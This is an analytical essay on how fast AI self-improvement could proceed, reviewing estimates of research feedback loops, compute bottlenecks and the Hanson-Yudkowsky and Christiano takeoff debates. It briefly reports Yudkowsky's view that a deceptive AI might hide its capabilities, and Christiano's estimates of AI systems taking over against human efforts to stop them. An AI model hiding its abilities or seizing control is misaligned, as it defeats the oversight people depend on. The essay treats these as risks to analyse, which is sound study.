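Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued that automating AI research could set off accelerating progress, but had not estimated how far it would go. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They considered AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimated that *r* was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and thought there was about a 60% chance that progress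 would accelerate after the initial jump.

A rough calculation shows how much that range matters. Thirty systems working at 30 times human speed supply 900 times as much labour. With λ at 0.37, research goes about 12 times faster, and the first doubling of efficiency takes one to two weeks. A thousandfold gain takes more than three years if *r* is 0.4, about three months if *r* is 1.2, and about two months if *r* is 3.6.

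Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values and estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means what developers have recently achieved in a year from better software and more chips together, roughly a tenfold gain in effective compute. Three years is about the progress from GPT-4 in early 2023 to the best models of early 2026. That would be a very large change for governments to deal with in less than a year, but it might well fall short of superintelligence.

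More chips would speed this up but might not carry it much further. Davidson guesses that tripling compute might make the later part of the process two to three times faster, so that ten years of progress would take six months instead of twelve. But progress slows soon after *r* falls below one, and the total might be about eleven years of progress with or without the extra compute.

A median of 1.2 is close enough to one that modest errors could change the answer. One likely source is that some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to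 have risen about 3.3-fold. But in a takeoff on fixed chips, the company would have to use the new methods at the old scale, where the gain is only 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks this effect is probably small, because companies are likely to compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. He may be right, but even a small effect could lower *r* below 1. In his example, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, which would reduce an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9. Companies could settle the question by publishing how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, as Davidson asks them to.

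The need for compute to run experiments could lower *r* much further. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* discusses a version of the model in which research needs both labour and compute, and compute accounts for two-thirds of the combined input. If the stock of chips is fixed, only labour, the other third, can grow. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts them below one on the growth rates used there. The result depends heavily on the two-thirds figure, and nobody has tested how well a very large amount of clever labour could make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the shortage of compute among the strongest objections to the scenario.

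The estimates may also be too low, because the model treats a cleverer AI researcher as worth some larger number of ordinary ones. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's work objected that, a few months in, the best AI might have ideas that no number of people could have had. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from cleverer researchers rather than more of them, and said he had tried to allow for this. He looked at how much a small difference in ability speeds up research today and assumed that each further difference of the same size would help just as much. His median values imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute yields researchers who make progress four times as fast. When he checked this against other estimates, including a survey of AI researchers done for AI 2027, he got only 2.2 times.

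That check suggests he may have given too much weight to ability, at least within the human range. There are no researchers above that range to measure. The best AI might also find many ideas that no one before it could reach, which would make each gain in ability worth more than the last.

By the time an AI can replace all the researchers, weaker AI systems will have been helping them for some time and will have found many of the easier improvements. That AI will therefore have fewer improvements left to find than one that arrived suddenly in today's laboratories.

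### How far software could go

Even if *r* starts above one, it can't stay there forever, because there is a limit to how efficiently software can turn computing power into intelligence. Improvements get scarce as software approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden put it between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first AI that could fully automate AI research. Matching the human brain's learning efficiency would account for roughly 2 to 6 of those orders of magnitude, and surpassing it for the other 4 to 10.

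Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives several reasons to think software could do much better than the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains have to grow, stay fed and fit inside a skull, and they can pass on what they learn only through language. Some people also learn much faster than others whose brains are nearly the same.

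The size of these advantages is much harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden guessed that better data alone could make learning between three and 300 times more efficient, and that fundamentally better learning algorithms might add another factor of three to 30. They got many of these figures by asking interviewees to estimate the gains. A critic asked why the second factor could not be 300, or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. Davidson accepted that this part was "especially ungrounded" and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range he had used.

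Another reader added up the individual estimates and found that their upper ends came to 14 orders of magnitude above the brain. The paper had given 12 before reducing the figure to ten. Davidson reran the model with an upper end of 16. The chance of more than three years of progress in less than a year barely changed, but the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in less than four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. A high ceiling therefore matters mostly for the most extreme outcomes, while the starting speed and *r* matter far more for the first few years' worth of progress.

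Past progress is only weak evidence of where the limit on software improvement lies. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and it didn't find much larger gains over any period. Davidson and Houlden took this as a reason to doubt a gain of ten orders of magnitude. But Epoch AI was measuring how much compute developers needed to repeat an old result, which can't keep falling forever because even a weak model needs some compute. A takeoff depends on how much better a model developers can make with the same compute, and Davidson knew of no data on that. The cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, so gains of that size do happen, although this one took 36 years and a worldwide industry.

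Part of the case for a high ceiling comes from *Chinchilla scaling*, a rule named after a language model that Google DeepMind trained in 2022. For a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on a little data or a smaller one on more, and the rule gives the best balance. It implies that the human brain is far too big for the amount it experiences in a lifetime, and that an ideal brain would be about the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. James Tillman says he doubts the estimate based on this in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

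The trade is somewhat plausible because it would keep the total amount of computation at about the same order of magnitude. A honeybee has about a million neurons, some 86,000 times fewer than a person, and a million years is about 33,000 times as long as thirty years. But DeepMind's researchers worked out the rule from language models trained on text, with at most about 16 billion adjustable numbers, while the human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Nobody has shown that the same balance holds for a network thousands of times larger that learns by seeing and acting, or that a million neurons could hold everything an expert knows, however long the training. If the rule doesn't carry over to brains, the ceiling could be several orders of magnitude lower.

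Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks there is little room to improve on the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that good programmers soon get nearly everything they can out of new hardware. His example is John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, who did this with each new generation of computers. Cannell also rejects the idea that AI will think better than people by avoiding their biases, because developers train AI on human writing and it picks up human ways of thinking, including the faults.

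Carmack's work is a doubtful guide to AI because he knew exactly what his programs had to do, whereas nobody knows the best way to learn from experience. AI developers have also found large gains in efficiency year after year. Cannell could reply that they found many of those gains only because they kept getting more computing power. If so, a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips would soon stall.

Physical limits on energy are prominent in this dispute, but they add little to the case for a takeoff driven by software alone. They leave room for better hardware, which a takeoff on existing chips can't use. Davidson estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 20 watts, which makes it more energy-efficient than today's chips. The laws of thermodynamics would allow conventional computers to be nearly a million times more energy-efficient than the brain.

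Even if Cannell is right that no software can learn more efficiently than a brain, Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that AI could still become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before it caught up. An H100's peak speed matches Davidson's figure for the brain. At 30% of that speed, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could by then run about 450,000 AI systems with the computing power of a human brain, or a smaller number of larger or faster ones. That might be enough to change the world, but any further growth would then require new chips.

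The growth equation also leaves out sudden changes in the kind of AI that developers build, such as a shift to the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1*. Discovering how to build such an AI could give a developer a gain of several orders of magnitude at once, even with *r* below one. Estimates of *r* from the steady improvement of language models would not help predict such a discovery.

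## The case for a gradual takeoff across many projects

A developer whose software improves very quickly gains no lead if its rivals' software improves just as quickly. Robin Hanson made this point central to his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He expected AI systems, their owners and the economy around them to speed up together, with no single project outgrowing the rest.

### Thousands of small insights

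*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts from 2008. Hanson's first post describes an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this could work. Sets of tools sometimes improve one another for a while, but these bursts usually end quickly. Hanson counts at most three in history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

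Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood very early what computers could do, and he had a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

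Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to produce more. A mouse makes a programmer a little faster but no smarter, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. This is a fair answer, and it makes Engelbart's case weak evidence about how strong an AI's feedback loop would be. It is better evidence that a good idea can need a great deal of further work by other people before it produces results.

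The two also disagreed about how much of intelligence is *content* (accumulated knowledge and skills) and how much is *architecture* (the basic design of the mind). Hanson imagined a group of people with better-designed brains living alone in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would outcompete them because it has so much more knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that other animals had millions of years' head start on humans and lost anyway because they lacked the right architecture. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones.

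### Copying, trade and secrecy

If progress comes in many small pieces, each project will find some of them and want the rest. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need supplies from one another. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every alternative on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor but expected self-improvement to outweigh the ones that keep competitors close.

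Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a writer on AI and economics, made the disagreement more precise in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. He pointed out that self-improvement can be very fast and still not produce a single winner. To produce one, it has to be the *fastest* route to better AI. If a project can improve faster by buying chips, licensing algorithms or selling its services, its progress will depend on everyone else's.

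In his model, an AI's intelligence depends on its software *S*, which it can improve only by its own work, and its hardware *H*, which it buys with money it earns. Intelligence rises with *S*<sup>α</sup>*H*<sup>β</sup>, where α and β measure how much each matters. The AI's best strategy is to spend a share α/(α+β) of its effort on improving its software and the rest on earning money. If software matters twice as much as hardware, it spends two-thirds of its effort on software. The split stays the same even if chips get cheaper.

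But if borrowed or other outside money pays for more than hardware's share of the investment, the AI should spend all its own effort on software. AI developers today are roughly in this position, because investors and customers pay for the chips. Hoffman's model then resembles Yudkowsky's scenario, provided the developer can keep its improvements secret. If developers share or license their improvements, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading AI.

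The growth equation from "The case for a takeoff driven by software alone" shows roughly how much sharing matters. Suppose a leader has four rivals, each with as many chips as it has, and the rivals share all their software with each other. Together they have four times the leader's research capacity. To keep improving faster than theirs, the leader's software must already be more efficient by a factor of 4<sup>*r*/(*r*−1)</sup>. If *r* is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, that factor is about seven. At their median of 1.2 it is about 4,000, and if *r* is one or less, no lead is big enough.

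But companies rarely share this much. If the four rivals work separately, even a small lead in efficiency keeps growing as long as *r* is above one. The same is true if the leader has as many chips as all its rivals together. So one project can win without a secret breakthrough, but only if the others stay divided or short of chips. Nobody can buy many new chips in a few weeks, so rivals would have to catch up mainly through copying, licensing or theft.

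### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on people's ratings of its answers, took over the gradualist side of the debate with a 2018 essay. He proposed a test based on world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected output to double over a four-year period that ended before the first one-year doubling began. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to an average of about 19% for four years before it reached 100%.

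Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", though it would be faster than any economic growth in history. His "fast takeoff" is much broader than Yudkowsky's, since it includes any takeoff in which the one-year doubling comes first, even if the process takes a year or two. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave this broader kind of fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He thought a takeoff in weeks, or by a small team, was very unlikely.

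His main argument is that if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a year earlier. When a great deal of money is at stake, companies look hard for every improvement, so they won't overlook for years a simple change that makes their product ten times better. Self-improvement should also arrive gradually. Before AI is very good at AI research, it will be mediocre at it, and before that it will be a small help to human researchers.

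### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in late 2021. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships.

Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for him, but replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could have made them much better at it. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales jump overnight when it finally does. A company that cared about profit would have done this years ago, and AI developers care very much about making their AI more capable. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, since developers do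 try to build general systems, but he didn't think it was a reason to expect a useful, slightly weaker version years earlier. Christiano has the stronger argument, because AI developers are already looking for the kind of simple improvements that evolution wasn't selecting for.

Yudkowsky had a stronger reply on self-improvement. He accepted that mediocre self-improvement would come before the powerful kind, but asked how long before. Christiano's argument required a gap of years, and Yudkowsky thought it might be a month or an hour. He pointed again to the nuclear pile, where a tiny change in *k* around one makes an enormous difference, to argue that a takeoff could be very short even if ability rose without jumps.

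Alexander found the comparison with *k* confusing, because improvements to an AI don't decay as a chain reaction does. If an AI finds one improvement a year, it still has that improvement when it finds the next. He also thought that AI would take over the research bit by bit. A discovery that now takes a thousand hours of human work might later take a hundred, then one, so the loop has no obvious starting point. On this view, the pace just before AI takes over the last of the human work is a guide to the pace just after. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a gap, in which better AI adds very little until it suddenly adds a great deal. Such gaps are possible, but Yudkowsky gave little evidence for one here.

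Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what to measure. Language models had improved fairly smoothly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but nobody could tell from that score when a model would become able to write a program, let alone design a weapon. Yudkowsky said that people can nearly always find a smooth graph afterwards. Christiano offered to make predictions about whatever Yudkowsky cared about, including revenue and jobs. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be doing other work worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and more likely about a trillion.

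Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give this kind of warning. Governments can delay self-driving cars for years, but a developer doesn't need their approval to improve its AI in its own data centre. A deceptive AI might also hide how capable it was. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) raised with Christiano the related puzzle of why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing even though METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had found that AI progress had doubled. Yudkowsky's view makes such a gap easier to explain, although slower revenue growth can have many other causes.

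Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found something to bet on, the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano at first gave less than 4%. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. On those numbers, the result favours Yudkowsky by at least four to one. But it is only one result in mathematics, and two companies achieved it in the same month, which doesn't suggest that one project is leaving the others behind.

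### Whose predictions were better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about 15 years after the debate, checks predictions from roughly 700 pages of it against later events. It rates Hanson's record as slightly better overall.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers build AI by entering facts by hand? | A promising approach | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
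| What will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as their designs become more alike | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Computing power and content | Algorithms | Hanson |
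| Will progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Probably Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | Much less, given the right design | Unclear |

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a project whose staff have spent decades typing in facts about the world for a computer to reason with. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky said Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. Language models can do far more than Cyc, and they learn from text without any of its hand-coded facts.

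Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that used graphics chips to train a much larger network than would otherwise have been practical. Over the next eight years, the compute used for large training runs doubled about every six months. His estimate could still be right about what is physically possible, since nobody knows the smallest computer that could run such a mind. But it was badly wrong as a guide to how people would get there, and it made a secret project in a basement look much more likely than it was.

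Several readers disagreed with the retrospective and thought Yudkowsky was right that AI systems can't easily share what they know, since developers usually train new models from scratch and two language models can't simply exchange what they have learned. The retrospective replies, in effect, that people do reuse parts of trained networks, and can even average the numbers in two related image generators to get a working mixture. Whether a single project wins depends more on whether rivals can catch up than on how they do it. A rival can train on a leading model's answers, as MiniMax did with Claude, without seeing its internal numbers.

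One reader also gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting very general AI designs and for expecting AI sooner, but counted huge investment, and large projects selling their products to the world, in Hanson's favour. Yudkowsky has since said he argued in the debate that fairly simple designs would work across many fields. The retrospective searched for a clear statement of this and found none, although he said that AI as good as people at a job like biological research could learn many other jobs.

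AlphaGo Zero's success without human games supports Yudkowsky's view that AI can do without human knowledge, but DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, which is more like the real world than Go is, needed human data to get started. Language models depend on human data far more. Hanson's idea of content therefore looks right for the AI that developers have built, although he was wrong about the form the content would take.

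Several companies now have models of similar ability, all trained at great expense by similar methods. This is much closer to the world Hanson described than to the one Yudkowsky did. But nearly all of this evidence comes from years when people did the research, and Yudkowsky's central claim is about what happens once AI does it. The evidence should therefore count only slightly against that claim. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a takeoff would begin with one project already far ahead.

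### Gradual progress can still be fast and dangerous

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense means that AI changes the world more, and earlier, than it would in a fast one, because the weaker systems that come before superintelligence are already very powerful. Christiano never treated a gradual takeoff as the comforting option, though people sometimes do. It gives people warning and a chance to learn from weaker AI, but many companies and governments would be reacting at once, and a plan made at the start might be useless by the end.

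In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to 12 months. By a takeover, as distinct from a takeoff, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even an American president who wanted to stop them could not. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the chance over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

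Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI takeover in the next year alone is nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying his main short-term worry is that developers are automating AI research itself, which could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now.

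These numbers are judgements rather than the output of a model, but they come from the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. They also put Christiano's original forecast in doubt. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period. If superintelligence arrived within a year and output doubled the year after, his test for a gradual takeoff would not be met, and the takeoff would be fast by a definition he thought less likely to apply. Hanson's side of the argument would hold up better, because Christiano also expects secrets to leak. He warns that China could steal a superintelligent model, or the methods for building it, in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Several projects could then have superintelligence at almost the same time, and possibly none of them could control it.

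### Organisations as the bottleneck

Other gradualists think the pace of change will depend less on AI's capability than on how quickly people and organisations adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an early version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors in it.

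Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also ask whether regulators could make the trials faster, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers.

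Slow adoption is a good reason to expect a delay between a breakthrough and its effects on most people's lives, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow takeoff. An AI developer can use its latest model for research before any hospital, regulator or customer adopts it. Yudkowsky used almost the same observation to argue that there would be little economic warning. Both arguments could be right, in which case AI might become superintelligent while most offices still worked much as before.

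Kapoor and colleagues also make an argument that applies inside the data centre. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. They asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If choosing a worthwhile question is a large part of AI research, people may remain necessary for longer than coding tests suggest, which would keep the pace of research closer to a human one.

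The rejected papers are evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers completely. They are weaker evidence about how much AI could speed up research, since developers don't need AI to produce publishable papers. An agent that finds a way to train the same model with half the compute has made a large contribution, and its developer can check the result by running the training.

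## Whether experiments, training time and data hold the process back

That training takes chips and time, and the growth equation in "The case for a takeoff driven by software alone" leaves out both. It assumes that extra research labour always speeds up progress, that every improvement takes effect at once, and that the AI will have enough data to learn from. If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, a takeoff could still happen, but probably not in weeks.

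### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose AI gives a developer a hundred times as much research labour but no new chips. The speed-up in its research depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a company then uses 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2 and the company can easily swap one for the other. If it uses only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5 and it needs the two in fairly fixed proportions.

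If compute *K* and labour *L* both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula for research output is

(½*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

When σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are −1, so a hundred times the labour multiplies output by 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98. When σ is exactly one, output is the square root of *K* × *L*.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
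|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would speed up software progress only about 30 times. At 30 times the recent pace, efficiency would still double in under five days and rise a thousandfold in under seven weeks, provided improvements got no harder to find. But the developer would struggle to get near that limit, because a hundred times the labour would make research only six times faster, and making it 20 times faster would take about 100,000 times the labour.

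In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for AI developers, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The simplest interpretation is that compute was replacing people, which gives a σ of 2.58.

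Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the best current models, instead of raw compute. As models grew, each such experiment needed more compute, and its price rose faster than wages. Yet wages made up a falling share of spending, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without the experiments. The model's estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, a hundred times the labour would add nothing.

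We can't tell from the data which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. A different but constant ratio wouldn't affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because it assumes in effect that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed the same for a decade. The first is also uncertain, because it fell from above one to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

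People who expect a fast takeoff think AIs doing research would need fewer large experiments, because they could choose them better and do most of their testing on small models. In six weeks, Colossus 2 could supply about 63 million chip-days (one chip-day is one H100 working for one day). If the AIs themselves needed no chips, that would be enough for about 12 training runs of 50,000 H100s for 100 days, or more than 12,000 runs a thousandth of that size. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the results of small experiments also hold for large models.

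### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with a version that lacked the improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed little in total, at least in small models. The switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the run, mattered much more. They estimate that pretraining methods have become about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small runs and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest.

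This slows progress on a fixed stock of chips and also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An AI researcher who tests ideas on small models might discard the next transformer because it looks like a minor improvement. In Forethought's podcast, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the same problem with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text and whose benefits also appear only in large models.

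*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how progress could stall without new chips. Suppose an AI's capability is its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

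In reply, they suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, and the stock would be enormous by a university's standards, but nobody knows how many such methods there are.

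Davidson has argued that scale probably had a small effect on past progress, but he also says in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve his median estimate of *r*, the ratio that has to be above one for progress to accelerate, from 1.2 to 0.6. He accepts that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

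### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Whitfill and their co-authors tried to measure the whole feedback loop instead of guessing σ. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the strengths of these effects is greater than one.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which works out to an increase of roughly 15% per point.

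Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers in 2026, they estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came with those 16 points, it would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

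The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. It relies on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. If efficiency has instead grown sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, and research effort has still tripled, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the loop would already be close to sustaining itself. If research effort has more than tripled, the threshold goes back up.

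Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, draws on the same model to make a much more sceptical case. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, whereas the 9% and 15% figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but he argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

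He also argues that AI's impressive research results come with sharply diminishing returns. A METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding more by the time each run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept making progress for longer, at about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. If agents at a large developer also stop finding improvements this quickly, a million copies may not achieve much more than a thousand.

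Naam's claim that there is no sign of acceleration has held up less well, since METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (see "How much AI is speeding up AI research so far"). Naam warned that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham reviewed the possible bottlenecks, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

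### How many rounds fit into six weeks

Even when self-improvement is strong, each development cycle takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the self-improvement loop a reproduction number, similar to the *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile. This number determines whether improvements compound from one cycle to the next, but not how fast progress is. Progress can be rapid without compounding, and improvements can begin to compound before anyone sees progress accelerate.

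In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out how much the length of each round of improvement matters. Improvement comes in steps, because an AI has to finish building a better AI before the new one can start work. Growth equations that treat improvement as continuous can have a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite.

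Ord proved that growth in steps has a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold:

- Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into a year. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter, the total time grows without limit.
- Capability grows without limit as the rounds go on. The gains don't have to get bigger. Adding the same small amount each time is enough.

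If every round takes at least a day, at most 42 rounds fit into six weeks. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. How short the rounds can get therefore matters most.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If an AI's capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after and so on, the growth rate keeps rising but capability stays finite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely. In one scenario he finds plausible, the rounds get shorter as AI takes over the research, until they reach a minimum length. Progress then continues at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off.

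In Ord's examples, a round can take anywhere from seconds, for a change to the *scaffolding* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), to decades, for a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips. Pretraining is nearer the middle of that range, and reinforcement learning can be much quicker than pretraining. DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning for its early reasoning model R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, although leading developers now use far more computing power for this stage.

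The last column below gives the improvement that each round would have to bring for efficiency to rise a thousandfold in six weeks.

| One round | Length | Full rounds in six weeks | Gain needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model like GPT-4.5 | 90 to 165 days | None | |
| Reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's | About 8 days | 5 | 4 times |
| A small adjustment to an existing model | About 1 day | 42 | 18% |

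These counts leave out the time it takes to think of an improvement and test it. At the recent rate of about a sixfold gain a year, developers need about nine months for a fourfold gain and about a month for 18%. In the last row, the AI would have to make a month's progress every day without pretraining a new model. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could do this. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding may improve for a while, but he expects it to run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

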